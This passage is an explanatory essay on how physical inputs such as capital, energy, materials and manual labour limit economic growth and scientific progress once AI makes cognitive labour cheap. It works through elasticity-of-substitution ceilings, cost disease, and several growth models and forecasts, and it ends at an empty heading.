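# Physical limits on growth and science when cognitive labour is cheap

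## What becomes cheap and what does not

Economic growth and scientific progress both need thinking and physical work. AI now does a large and growing share of skilled thinking at low cost, but steel still has to be made in furnaces, goods still have to be moved by ship and lorry, and power stations still take years to build. How much cheap thinking can help an economy or a science depends on what else the work needs and whether better thinking can reduce that need.

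One mathematical result needed almost nothing but cognitive labour. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, so that a flow that starts smoothly reaches unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. AI agents, which are copies of a model that work on their own and exchange messages, produced the proof. About 10,000 of them ran for about 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, took another 17 hours. Credit for the result is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on closely related equations, has asked whether OpenAI's model learned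 from drafts in the company's coding tool. OpenAI denies having seen the work, but cannot rule out that de-identified data from it improved the model.

Reasoning cannot replace the collisions in a particle collider, which takes decades to plan and build. Physicists made the case for the Large Hadron Collider in 1984. According to CERN's *FCC Study media kit*, approval then took some 10 years and the magnets took 25, and a successor is due in the mid-2040s at the earliest. A finished proof does not by itself produce a working technology either. In *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Kovac warns that practical uses of the Navier–Stokes result may be years away, if they come at all.

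### The price of thinking

OpenAI's representatives said that a customer running a similar effort would have paid $15 million, Live Science reported. The programmer Simon Willison reached the same figure on his weblog by applying the public rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to the 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) that the agents produced across every problem they attempted. Only about 130 billion of those tokens went into Navier–Stokes, so that problem cost roughly $6.5 million. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 agent-hours at about $7 each, which is cheap for research mathematics but far from free. This arithmetic is rough, because the model was an internal one and its running cost is not public.

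The price of cognitive labour should keep falling. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, observes that the cost of any fixed level of AI capability drops quickly from year to year. But AI runs on chips housed in buildings that draw electricity, so it is subject to some of the same physical limits as everything else. Binder therefore treats chips as capital goods, which an economy has to manufacture like any other machine. "Nearly free" is best read as meaning that an extra hour of analysis costs so little that nobody would delay a project to avoid paying for it.

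### Cognitive labour and the two cases

Cognitive labour is work done by thinking, such as design, analysis, planning and supervision, rather than by moving matter. A useful test is whether people can do the work remotely, purely by processing information, which is how the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu define the "intelligence sector" in Transformer's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*. One job can include both kinds of work, as when a surgeon makes a diagnosis, which is cognitive labour, and then an incision, which is physical.

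An economics paper, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), puts the same division into a formula:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Here Y is output, and K is physical capital, meaning all the machines that perform physical actions, including robots and the chips that AI runs on. H is human cognitive work, which the function G combines with the work of AI into a single supply of instructions. The paper assumes that machines and instructions are complements (their elasticity of substitution is below 1), so production needs both. For example, digging a hole takes both an excavator and instructions for operating it.

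If AI increased a thousandfold, the supply of instructions would rise but K would stay the same. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) bases its model on this mismatch, with AI growing at the speed of computer science while physical capital and labour do not. Kording and Marinescu call the result "intelligence saturation", which Penn Today explains as diminishing benefits from added intelligence when physical inputs stay constant.

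That last condition matters because physical inputs need not stay constant. How fast they can grow depends heavily on who does the physical work. In the thinking-only case, AI makes cognitive labour nearly free, but physical work still needs people. Under full automation, AI and robots together can do all the work in production.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, estimates the gain in the thinking-only case. In its scenario, manual workers wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI watches them work and advises each of them in real time. Bringing ordinary workers closer to the best ones might double output. Running every firm as well as the top firms might triple it. Moving displaced office workers into manual work could double it again. Together these gains multiply output by 12, which the note rounds to about 10.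 The threefold gain from management looks generous, since top firms may also have better equipment and locations, which AI cannot provide. We can be more confident that the gain would happen only once than about its size. Once everyone who can do physical work is doing it about as well as a person can, growth is again limited by the number of workers.

Full automation removes that ceiling. At present, as Binder puts it, "you cannot manufacture new workers", so there is little point in building factories that nobody could staff, and people consume about four-fifths of output. Robots can be manufactured, so output can go into more robots and factories, which raise output further. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a longer treatment of the same idea, says that growth is then limited by how fast physical capital can reproduce itself. Binder calculates from US industrial data that physical output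 could double roughly every year. Forethought also estimates about a year, using cruder methods.

The thinking-only case ends somewhere near a tenfold increase, whereas an economy that doubles every year passes that level in three years and four months and keeps growing. An argument that is sound in one case can therefore be badly wrong in the other. A shortage of electricians, for example, is a serious objection to rapid growth if people do the wiring but is irrelevant if machines do it.

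Forethought expects the thinking-only case to last for some time, because data about physical tasks are scarce and expensive to collect, and because even a perfect robot design would take years to turn into millions of robots. Binder thinks that the capability for both cognitive and physical work, at least, would arrive all at once. Industrial arms have beaten human arms for strength and precision for half a century, and operators have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s. The missing part was cheap, competent control, which an AI able to do every remote job could provide. Both accounts still imply a period when cognitive labour is abundant and physical labour is scarce, because Binder also accepts that few of the robots and automated factories exist yet and that total production would need several years to double for the first time.

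In a mixed case, people might still have to do one task in every twenty. Binder argues that production could then grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone released from the other nineteen tasks could take up the remaining one. Such an economy would behave like full automation for about four doublings and then like the thinking-only case. This assumes that the released workers can do the remaining task, which is less obvious if that task is specialised.

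### Four kinds of constraint

People use "physical limit" for obstacles that have little in common. Some are laws of nature, such as a thermodynamic floor, which is the least energy that physics allows for a given transformation. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature, for instance, takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Engineers can bring a chip closer to this floor or redesign a calculation so that it erases fewer bits, but they cannot lower the floor itself.

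How much a finite stock limits growth depends mostly on how good the substitutes are. Oil is the only resource Binder expects to run truly short, with the cheap reserves gone once the economy has grown severalfold. Cognitive labour can't add oil to the ground, but it can help locate more of what is there and work out what to use instead. Binder estimates that an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

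Another limit is equipment that takes time to build. Machine tools cut and shape the metal parts of other machines, including other machine tools, and Binder notes that they would be in short supply at the start of any robot boom. They are an accumulable input, meaning that an economy can increase its stock of them by investing output, and no law of nature prevents it from having a hundred times as many. But existing tools have to make the new ones, which causes a delay that better planning can shorten, though not eliminate.

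Finally, some obstacles are rules or preferences. Parents may want a human babysitter however good robots become, in which case the number of people willing to do the job would still limit the supply. Regulation can also remain a limit as technology improves, since a government can change a rule quickly or leave it in place for decades.

Delays usually combine several of these. Developing a new drug involves waiting for cells to divide, for laboratory equipment and for a regulator, so anyone estimating how AI would change the schedule has to consider each wait separately.

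### Marginal returns to intelligence

The best-known attempt to analyse it is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist. The essay borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. The marginal return to labour, land or capital is how much one more unit adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei suggests considering the marginal returns to intelligence by asking, for each task, how much being smarter helps and how soon.

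Amodei describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works unsupervised for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer and give instructions to people. This is mostly the thinking-only case, though access to robots and equipment allows some physical work. Amodei expects the effect of such a system to fall between transforming the world in days and adding very little, and he lists five factors that could limit it.

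The first limit he lists is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own rate, hardware takes time to make, and experiments often have to happen in sequence because each depends on the last. The second is the need for data. His example is particle physics, where researchers already have many theories but lack the measurements to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

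His third factor, intrinsic complexity, has some mathematics behind it. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, a small error in the starting measurement grows exponentially. If the error begins at ε and grows as εe^(λt), where λ is a constant of the system, a forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size Δ, which happens at time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

Making the starting measurement a thousand times more accurate lengthens the forecast horizon T by 6.9/λ, where λ is the exponential rate at which small errors grow. Another thousandfold improvement adds only the same amount again. Because T grows with the logarithm of accuracy, enormous gains in precision or computing power extend forecasts only modestly, and the same limit applies to a cleverer forecaster.

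The other two factors are constraints from humans, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits, and physical laws, such as the speed of light. The list leaves out finite stocks such as land and ore. The omission is harmless in an essay chiefly about medicine and governance, but anyone applying the list to steel or housing has to add those stocks.

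Amodei's point about how these limits change over time is probably more useful than the list itself. A factor that severely limits progress at first may limit it less later, because researchers can apply intelligence to the obstacle. They might develop cell cultures to study questions that now require live animals, build an instrument to collect the missing data, or improve the way clinical trials run. Amodei expects the other factors to heavily limit what intelligence can achieve at the start, but expects intelligence to provide more and more ways around them, except for physical laws, which are absolute.

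His evidence comes from biology. The gene-editing technique CRISPR derives from a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s, but they took about 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. If the delay was mainly due to a shortage of insight, as he believes, then more insight would have shortened it, and he guesses that discoveries of this sort could come ten or more times as fast. The example is fair but selective, because insight was the scarce input for any discovery that somebody could have made earlier. Other discoveries need new data, and physicists could not have found the Higgs boson in 1985 by thinking harder about the data they had.

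Amodei expects AI to be used to build better AI, but he thinks this will affect the rest of science less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will become the limit. The second expectation is in tension with the first, because it holds only if ways around those factors are slow to find or build, and much smarter systems might find them faster. He says the key question is how fast these changes happen and in what order, and he answers it field by field with what he admits are guesses. For example, he guesses that most diseases could be defeated within 5 to 10 years of such AI arriving.

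### Units

The joule (J) is the unit of energy, and lifting a 100-gram apple by one metre takes about one. A watt (W) is one joule per second and measures the rate at which something uses or supplies energy. Embodied energy is the energy that goes into producing a material, and it is measured in megajoules (millions of joules) per kilogram, or MJ/kg. Producing a tonne of material at 20 MJ/kg takes 20,000 MJ, which is what a steady one-kilowatt supply delivers in about 230 days.

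An economy that grows continuously at a rate g per year is e^(gt) times its starting size after t years, so it doubles every 0.69/g years. At 3 percent a year, doubling takes 23 years. An economy that doubles every year has g = 0.69, but its output rises by 100 percent over the year rather than 69 percent because the additions made early in the year also grow. Over a decade, the economy growing at 3 percent becomes 1.35 times as large, and the one that doubles every year becomes 1,024 times as large unless something limits its growth first.

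## How one scarce input limits output when another is nearly free

How much output rises when one input becomes nearly free depends mainly on two numbers. One is the input's cost share, the fraction of total spending that goes to it. The other is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when their relative price changes. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 5 percent more machines per worker, σ is about 0.5. Together these numbers give an upper limit on how much free cognitive labour could raise output in an economy whose machines, land and supply of manual work stay as they are.

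### A ceiling from two numbers

Economists usually work this out with a production function in which σ is constant. Let X be the input that is about to become free and Z everything else:

Y = [αX^ρ + (1 − α)Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output and α is a weight between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and a negative power of a huge number is close to zero. So as X grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and output approaches (1 − α)^(1/ρ) × Z, a limit that only more Z can raise.

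Nobody can observe α directly, but national accounts record cost shares. Call the cost share of X a, so that Z's share is 1 − a. In a competitive market each input earns what its last unit adds to output, which makes Z's share equal to (1 − α)(Z/Y)^ρ. Raising that to the power 1/ρ gives exactly the ratio of new output to old:

new output / old output = (1 − a)^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 1, the production function becomes Y = X^a × Z^(1−a). Output no longer has a ceiling, because each doubling of X multiplies it by 2^a. When σ is above 1, output can grow through increases in X alone.

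Labour receives roughly 60 percent of income in the United States. If all labour became free while everything else stayed fixed, output would rise 1.4-fold, 2.5-fold or 39-fold, depending on which of three values is right for the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily labour can replace other inputs.

| Cost share of the free input | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
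| 2% (software) | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 33% (half of all labour) | 1.14 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 60% (all labour) | 1.4 | 2.5 | 39 |
| 95% (all but a fixed twentieth) | 2.7 | 20 | 160,000 |

Cognitive labour will never be entirely free, but when σ is low, output can get close to its ceiling anyway. If cognitive labour has a cost share of 60 percent and σ is 0.5, ten times as much labour multiplies output by 2.2, and the ceiling is 2.5. With the same cost share and σ at 0.8, ten times as much labour multiplies output by 3.4 and a thousand times as much multiplies it by 15, still far below the ceiling of 39.

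*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the same reasoning to software, which is about 2 percent of US GDP. Charles Jones told an audience at Stanford in May that infinite software would make the country 2 percent richer. That figure assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, at which the gain from making a small input infinite is almost the same as the input's cost share. At σ = 0.2, the gain is half a percent.

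This result depends on a narrow reading of the question, because it covers only an unlimited supply of what software does now. If software also drives a lorry, it replaces the driver, whose wages then belong in the cost share too. Most of the disagreement about AI and growth is over how large the cost share, a, becomes and how fast, rather than what happens at 2 percent.

### Cost disease

The ceiling applies to a single jump in improvement. When part of the economy improves year after year and the rest does not, the same arithmetic gradually slows growth. Economists call this cost disease, after William Baumol, who pointed out that a string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, while output per factory worker has multiplied. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become relatively expensive and take a growing share of spending.

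Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), treating AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. Tasks that machines do well become cheap, so they make up a smaller share of total spending. Growth then depends increasingly on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

For example, suppose half of spending goes to tasks that improve by 10 percent a year and half to tasks that improve by 1 percent, with σ at 0.5. Output growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by cost share, so it starts at 5.5 percent. After ten years the fast half has become so cheap that it takes only 29 percent of spending, and growth is down to 3.6 percent. After thirty years the fast tasks are still improving by 10 percent a year, but they take only a sixteenth of spending, so growth is 1.6 percent.

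Computers roughly fit this pattern. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers peaked at 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3 percent. If σ were above 1, cheaper computing should have raised that share.

Growth has not faded altogether because machines also take over new tasks, which moves spending back to the sectors where productivity rises quickly. This can roughly cancel the shift of spending toward slow sectors, which may be why US income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through both electrification and the computer. Aghion and his co-authors find that growth can still explode if AI automates everything, in research as well as production, because no slow sector then remains.

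### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) tries to estimate the speed of this race between automation and cost disease. Jones and Tonetti have revised the paper repeatedly, most recently in November 2026, and the numbers have changed with each draft.

The model economy has a fixed list of tasks, all of them essential. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is well below 1. A new technology counts as a better way of doing an old task. For example, a tractor steered by GPS is a new way to till the soil, which farmers once did by hand and then with an ox.

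In this setting the act of automating a task adds nothing to productivity. A firm switches from people to machines at the moment when the two cost the same, so nothing is saved on that day. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the speed of machines. In the March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti write productivity growth as

productivity growth = baseline + s × (machine improvement − human improvement)

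where s is capital's share of income, and the baseline is the rate at which people improve at their tasks plus any gain that has nothing to do with automation. For US private business between 1950 and 2023, productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and s averaged 0.35. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, which accounts for all of the growth and leaves a baseline of about −0.1. Had firms stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and merely kept improving the machines on the old ones, 87 percent of that growth would have been lost.

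These estimates depend on the share of tasks that machines do, which no statistical office measures. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in each decade. The resulting automated share for private business was a third in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means machines took over a little under 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half as high, the machines' lead of 3.6 points would shrink to 0.1. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti described the ChatGPT estimates as the weak link in their results.

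The choice of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, has firmer support. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour run from about 0.3 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, because the published figures include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines. The March draft uses 0.3. By the summer the value had been lowered to 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

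To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which part of output pays for research, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and output rises. In the slow version, machines keep improving at the rate they have across US business. In the fast version, every machine improves as quickly as machines in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people improve.

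On the slow path, the gains are small for decades. The January draft of Jones and Tonetti puts income per person 4 percent above its old trend in 2040 and 19 percent above it in 2060. The March draft lowers these figures to about 3 and 13 percent. Jones's May slides slightly raise the three marked points on the slow path, from 3, 13 and 35 percent above trend in March to 4, 15 and 38 percent.

The fast path changed more between the March and May versions. In March, growth approached 10 percent a year by 2040. In May, growth reaches 13 percent on this path, which Jones labels "Moore's Law Everywhere", and income is 1.5, 3.2 and then 23.5 times its old trend at the marked points. Growth that climbs from 4.7 to 13 percent over twenty years compounds to about 3.2 times the trend, so the second point is 2040 and the third must be around 2050. Although the model is famous for slow growth, it makes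 Americans about three times as rich as expected within 14 years if machines of every kind improve like computers.

Whether growth explodes in the end depends on how strongly each round of ideas feeds the next. The March draft measures this by a number Φ, which is approximately

Φ ≈ [human improvement + x/(1 − σ)] / g

where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and g is the growth rate of total output. Above 1, growth explodes. The slow path has Φ = 0.95 and heads for steady growth of 19 percent a year, though it takes well over a century to get close. The fast path has Φ of about 2 and would reach infinite income before 2060, which says only that something outside the model would have to give way first. A lower σ lowers Φ, because each newly automated task relieves less of the scarcity that remains.

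Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites two figures from the latest version that show the risk of low elasticity. A tenfold productivity gain on tasks worth 1 percent of GDP raises output by less than 1 percent, while a tenfold loss on the same tasks immediately cuts output by 68 percent. At σ = 0.2, the production function above gives the same fall and a gain of a quarter of a percent. The fall would be smaller once firms had time to move people and machines to the damaged tasks. Still, an economy with weak links can lose much more from a shortage of a small physical input than it can gain from a glut of one.

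There are two reasons for caution in applying a σ of 0.2 or 0.3 to something as general as AI. First, the elasticity may not be constant. *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, by Lashkari, Li and colleagues, adds the fixed cost of training a model for each task and finds that the elasticity between labour and AI starts above 1 and falls below it as automation spreads. Early gains could therefore exceed what the formula predicts, with the ceiling limiting output later. Second, the speed of automation matters. According to the survey in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues built a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

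Bayesian Investor objects to a more basic assumption in Jones and Tonetti's model, that human labour is the scarce input. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that will need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If general-purpose robots arrive around 2030, as Bayesian Investor expects, such tasks stop being weak links, and growth by 2040 could be at least 30 percent a year. The objection is right about the model, in which full automation makes output proportional to capital and capital can grow without limit. But Bayesian Investor's further claim that the elasticity then ceases to matter goes too far. The next weak links would be things like energy, as the same post accepts, and how much they limit growth also depends on an elasticity.

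### Restrepo's economy of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from the end point of Jones and Tonetti's fast path, where computers can do all economically valuable work, including physical work through machines they control. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if its quantity, or the value of an extra unit of it, must grow without limit for output to grow indefinitely. He thinks producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, logistics and science are likely examples. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity while the economy grows, without its price rising without limit. He suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

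Each unit of work takes either one unit of human labour or some quantity of compute, and the stock of compute, Q, grows without limit. If only people did a bottleneck task, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, so its price would rise until using compute for it became worthwhile. The economy therefore eventually automates every bottleneck, though it may leave some supplementary work to people.

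At that point human work and compute simply add up. A person who does a job that would otherwise take 100 units of compute has freed 100 units for other uses and is worth exactly that much. If all work is of the bottleneck kind, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + compute-equivalent of all human skills)

where A is the output from one unit of compute. Before automation, compute and people multiplied each other's usefulness, and a shortage of either held back both. Now the human term is a constant, and as Q grows output becomes proportional to it: twice the compute gives twice the output. Restrepo concludes that the economy can grow just by adding compute, with no other technological progress. Supplementary work adds a further fixed term and changes nothing in this.

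He puts the world's total compute at 10^21 operations a second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains come to roughly 10^26 to 10^28, so compute would have to grow about 80,000-fold to 8-million-fold to equal the human term. The estimate of the world total is a few years old, and better algorithms could shrink the gap. Even so, the linear economy begins only after somebody has manufactured, housed and powered an enormous number of chips.

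In Restrepo's production function the only inputs are kinds of work, but physical production also needs materials, space and energy, which labour cannot create. Compute can replace every worker at a steelworks, but the plant still needs ore. Restrepo suggests treating Q as a bundle of compute and energy where the work is physical. The algebra still works, but the bundle can grow only if both compute and energy grow.

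An input in fixed supply can cap output in an otherwise linear economy, even if it accounts for little of today's spending. Suppose that land takes 5 percent of spending. Doubling compute then no longer doubles output unless land doubles too. With σ at 1, the loss is small, since doubling everything except land multiplies output by 1.93 instead of 2. With σ at 0.5, output can never rise more than 20-fold, as in the last row of the table, and with σ at 0.25 the limit is 2.7-fold.

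### Which inputs stay fixed

All of these ceilings assume that everything except the free input stays fixed, but much of it would change. For example, people whose work AI takes over can do something else, but two estimates of the gain assume that every former office worker stays idle. By March, Jones and Tonetti had calculated that infinitely productive AI on all cognitive tasks would raise GDP by 18 percent, assuming those tasks make up a third of the economy and σ is 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones's summer essay treats cognitive labour as half of all inputs and finds a gain of 19 percent. The two results are similar because the essay's lower σ of 0.2 happens to offset the larger share.

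Output rises much more if those workers move to the tasks that machines don't do. Suppose people do every task at first, and then machines do 95 percent of them at no cost. With σ at 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if nobody changes jobs. If everyone moves to the remaining 5 percent of tasks, each has 20 times as many people and output rises 72-fold. Binder's estimate of a 20-fold rise in the same situation matches this formula with σ at zero, so it is at the cautious end of the range. A rise that large would need workers who can learn the remaining jobs, as well as tools and workplaces for all of them.

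When the scarce inputs can be accumulated, as machines, buildings and power stations can, the ceiling limits how fast output grows, not how large it can become. US capital is worth about two and a half years of output, so each dollar of it now yields 40 cents of output a year. If labour were free and every other input were capital, the 2.5-fold ceiling at σ = 0.5 would raise that to a dollar. An economy that invested 20 percent of its output and lost 5 percent of its capital to wear each year would then keep growing by 15 percent a year. At σ = 0.25, the same calculation gives 6 percent. It doesn't account for how fast factories could physically produce more factories, which is an engineering question.

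An economy can build more mines, smelters and power plants, so its supply of steel and electricity can grow as long as it has ore to dig and sites to build on. Space is closer to fixed. Once every input that can be expanded has grown, the remaining limit on output depends on the cost share of the inputs that can't, and on how easily other inputs can replace them (the elasticity of substitution, σ). Economists can partly measure σ from how buyers respond when energy prices rise. Today's cost share is an imperfect guide, because the share of a fixed input with σ below 1 rises as the other inputs grow.

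Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed this argument and eight others in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review of whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They thought most of the objections were unlikely to be decisive, and that explosive growth was plausible once AI can broadly substitute for human labour. But they listed physical bottlenecks in production, along with regulation and the pace of automation, among the open questions that rule out high confidence. Their caution about bottlenecks seems about right, because the ceiling this argument implies can move from 2.7-fold to 160,000-fold within the range of plausible elasticities.

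Economists and AI researchers still publish forecasts that barely overlap. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a baseline. They also believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, so doubts about the technology cannot explain the gap. Not all economists rule out fast growth. In the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Even if there is a limit on the level of output, output can grow quickly before reaching it.

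Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to bottlenecks, which economists regard as serious constraints on growth. He adds that Jones and Tonetti's model has little that is specific to AI. A growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all its parts, and its data come from decades when AI barely existed. The model therefore explains the past well but gives an optimist no reason to change their mind.

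He lists several changes that might bring the camps closer. Research in the model improves all tasks alike, whereas real firms would aim it at whichever bottleneck had become most expensive. AI could improve itself faster than it improves other machines. It might also make research more productive, so that parameters fitted to the past no longer hold. Digital workers could form a separate stock that grows with investment, unlike the human workforce. And people might do the bottleneck tasks together with AI, which would raise their output on those tasks.

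The first of these probably matters most for physical limits, since a high price for copper or floor space rewards using less of it. The digital workers would help only with work they can do, which in the thinking-only case excludes physical work. Adding land, ore or energy to the model as scarce inputs would slow growth rather than speed it up, but none of the five extensions does this. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them, and nobody has yet combined all of his in one model to see which camp the results support.

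## How far economies can replace scarce energy and materials

Before 2022, natural gas accounted for about 1 percent of German spending. An economist who knew only that figure would have expected a 10 percent cut in gas to reduce output by about 0.1 percent. An engineer who knew that glass furnaces burn gas, and that hospitals need medicine in glass bottles, would have expected a much larger loss. Economists infer an input's importance from what buyers pay for it and how they respond to price changes, while engineers start from what each process physically requires. In effect, they disagree about the elasticity of substitution, σ, and how long substitution takes.

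### Cost shares and physical requirements

The economist's estimate relies on the price of gas matching the value of what the last unit adds to output, so it works for small changes. It doesn't measure the value of the first units, which may be far higher than their price.

Vaclav Smil focuses on those first units. He calls steel, cement, plastics and ammonia the pillars of modern civilisation because the world uses enormous quantities of them and has no substitutes ready on that scale. Fertiliser made from ammonia helps to feed close to half of humanity, yet ammonia sales come to only about 0.1 percent of world GDP. Sales are that small because factories make enough ammonia to keep the last tonne cheap, but losing most of the supply would cause a famine.

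In a 2005 paper, Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr tried to show that energy explains far more of past growth than its share of costs suggests. They measured "useful work", the part of the energy supply that ends up driving machines or heating things. Using capital, labour and useful work as inputs, they reproduced US growth from 1900 to the mid-1970s, leaving almost none of it to be attributed to technology. But useful work rises when engines become more efficient, so the measure already includes much technological progress. It also rises when people get richer and buy more cars, so it is hard to tell whether energy use caused growth or resulted from it.

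David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, two economists who study how shocks spread through supply chains, found a way to correct the cost share for larger losses. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, explain it using gas. Approximately,

loss of national spending = average of the input's cost share before and after × fall in the input

where both changes are in logarithms. If substitutes are poor, buyers bid up the price and the cost share jumps. For example, suppose gas imports fall by 30 percent and gas goes from 1.2 to 4.8 percent of spending. The loss is then about 1 percent, compared with 0.4 percent using the original share. In the 1970s, oil went from about 2 to 8 percent of world GDP, so by this formula the shocks did two and a half times as much damage as oil's earlier share implied. The drawback is that nobody knows the second share in advance.

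### When a finite resource can sustain output

In 1974 Robert Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, and Partha Dasgupta with Geoffrey Heal published models of whether an economy that depends on a finite resource, such as oil, could sustain its output as the resource ran down. One case assumes that population and technology stay constant and that the economy can replace the resource only with capital.

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and the resource, is above 1, capital can eventually replace the resource entirely, but if σ is below 1, output per unit of the resource has an upper limit, however many machines the economy has. For example, if a tonne of oil can never yield more than $10,000 of output, a billion tonnes can never yield more than $10 trillion in total, so annual output has to fall towards zero.

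The case in between, σ = 1, is less obvious. Here output is

Y = K^a × R^b

where K is capital, R is the amount of the resource used each year, and a and b are their cost shares. To keep Y constant, R has to fall in proportion to K^(−a/b) as capital grows. If the economy invests the same amount every year, K grows in a straight line, and total resource use over all future years is finite only if a is greater than b. So a finite stock can support constant output forever, at some level, if capital's cost share exceeds the resource's. With capital at 30 percent and energy at 5 percent, the condition holds easily.

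Engineers distrust the model because, with those same shares, doubling the capital stock would let the economy produce the same output with 1/64 of the energy, and doubling it again would cut that to 1/4,096. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who brought thermodynamics into the subject, objected that machines are themselves made of materials and that every process dissipates energy. He must eventually be right about physical goods, because thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for each transformation. The model's result is more plausible if people gradually spend less on things like steel and more on things like music.

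Technology changes the result. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, a critique of the *Limits to Growth* studies, calculated how fast it has to improve for output per person to keep rising when σ is 1:

required improvement = (land share + resource share) × population growth + resource share × depletion rate

Nordhaus gave land and resources a 10 percent share each, with population growing by 1 percent a year and resource use falling by 0.5 percent. Technology then has to improve by 0.25 percent a year, and rich countries had historically managed 1 to 2 percent. But he also showed that if σ is below 1 and technology stands still, the resource's cost share climbs towards 100 percent and output eventually shrinks as fast as the resource supply. He concluded that theory alone could not settle the argument.

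Nordhaus put the cost of the thermodynamic problem Georgescu-Roegen raised at zero. Dissipated energy is a real loss, but the price of fuel already reflects it, and Georgescu-Roegen himself had written that all the Earth's natural resources were equivalent to only a few days of sunlight. This is a good answer to the claim that civilisation must run out of usable energy, but it leaves open how quickly people could build the equipment to collect the sunlight.

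### Energy use in the short run and the long run

*Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) uses US data to estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between fossil fuel and a combined input of capital and labour. Its model allows technology to improve the use of either input. If σ is near zero, users buy almost the same amount of fuel after a price rise, so fuel's share of costs moves with its price. US data fit this pattern, and the short-run estimate of σ is close to zero.

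Hassler and colleagues conclude that fuel becomes fairly replaceable in the long run, because research shifts towards saving whatever is scarce. Fuel-saving technology took off in the 1970s, when the oil shocks raised prices enough to make it worth developing. In their model, this research comes at the expense of research that saves capital and labour, but consumption could keep growing even if energy prices rose forever.

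Casey (2017) reproduces both elasticities with a putty-clay model. A firm can choose almost any level of energy efficiency before it builds a machine (the putty stage), but the machine's energy needs are fixed afterwards (the clay stage). Similarly, when petrol is expensive, a driver can drive less this week but can't get a more efficient engine until they buy another car.

Cheap cognitive labour would speed up only part of this substitution. AI could design more fuel-efficient engines sooner, without taking researchers away from other problems, but people or machines would still have to manufacture them and replace the old ones.

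### The German gas cutoff of 2022

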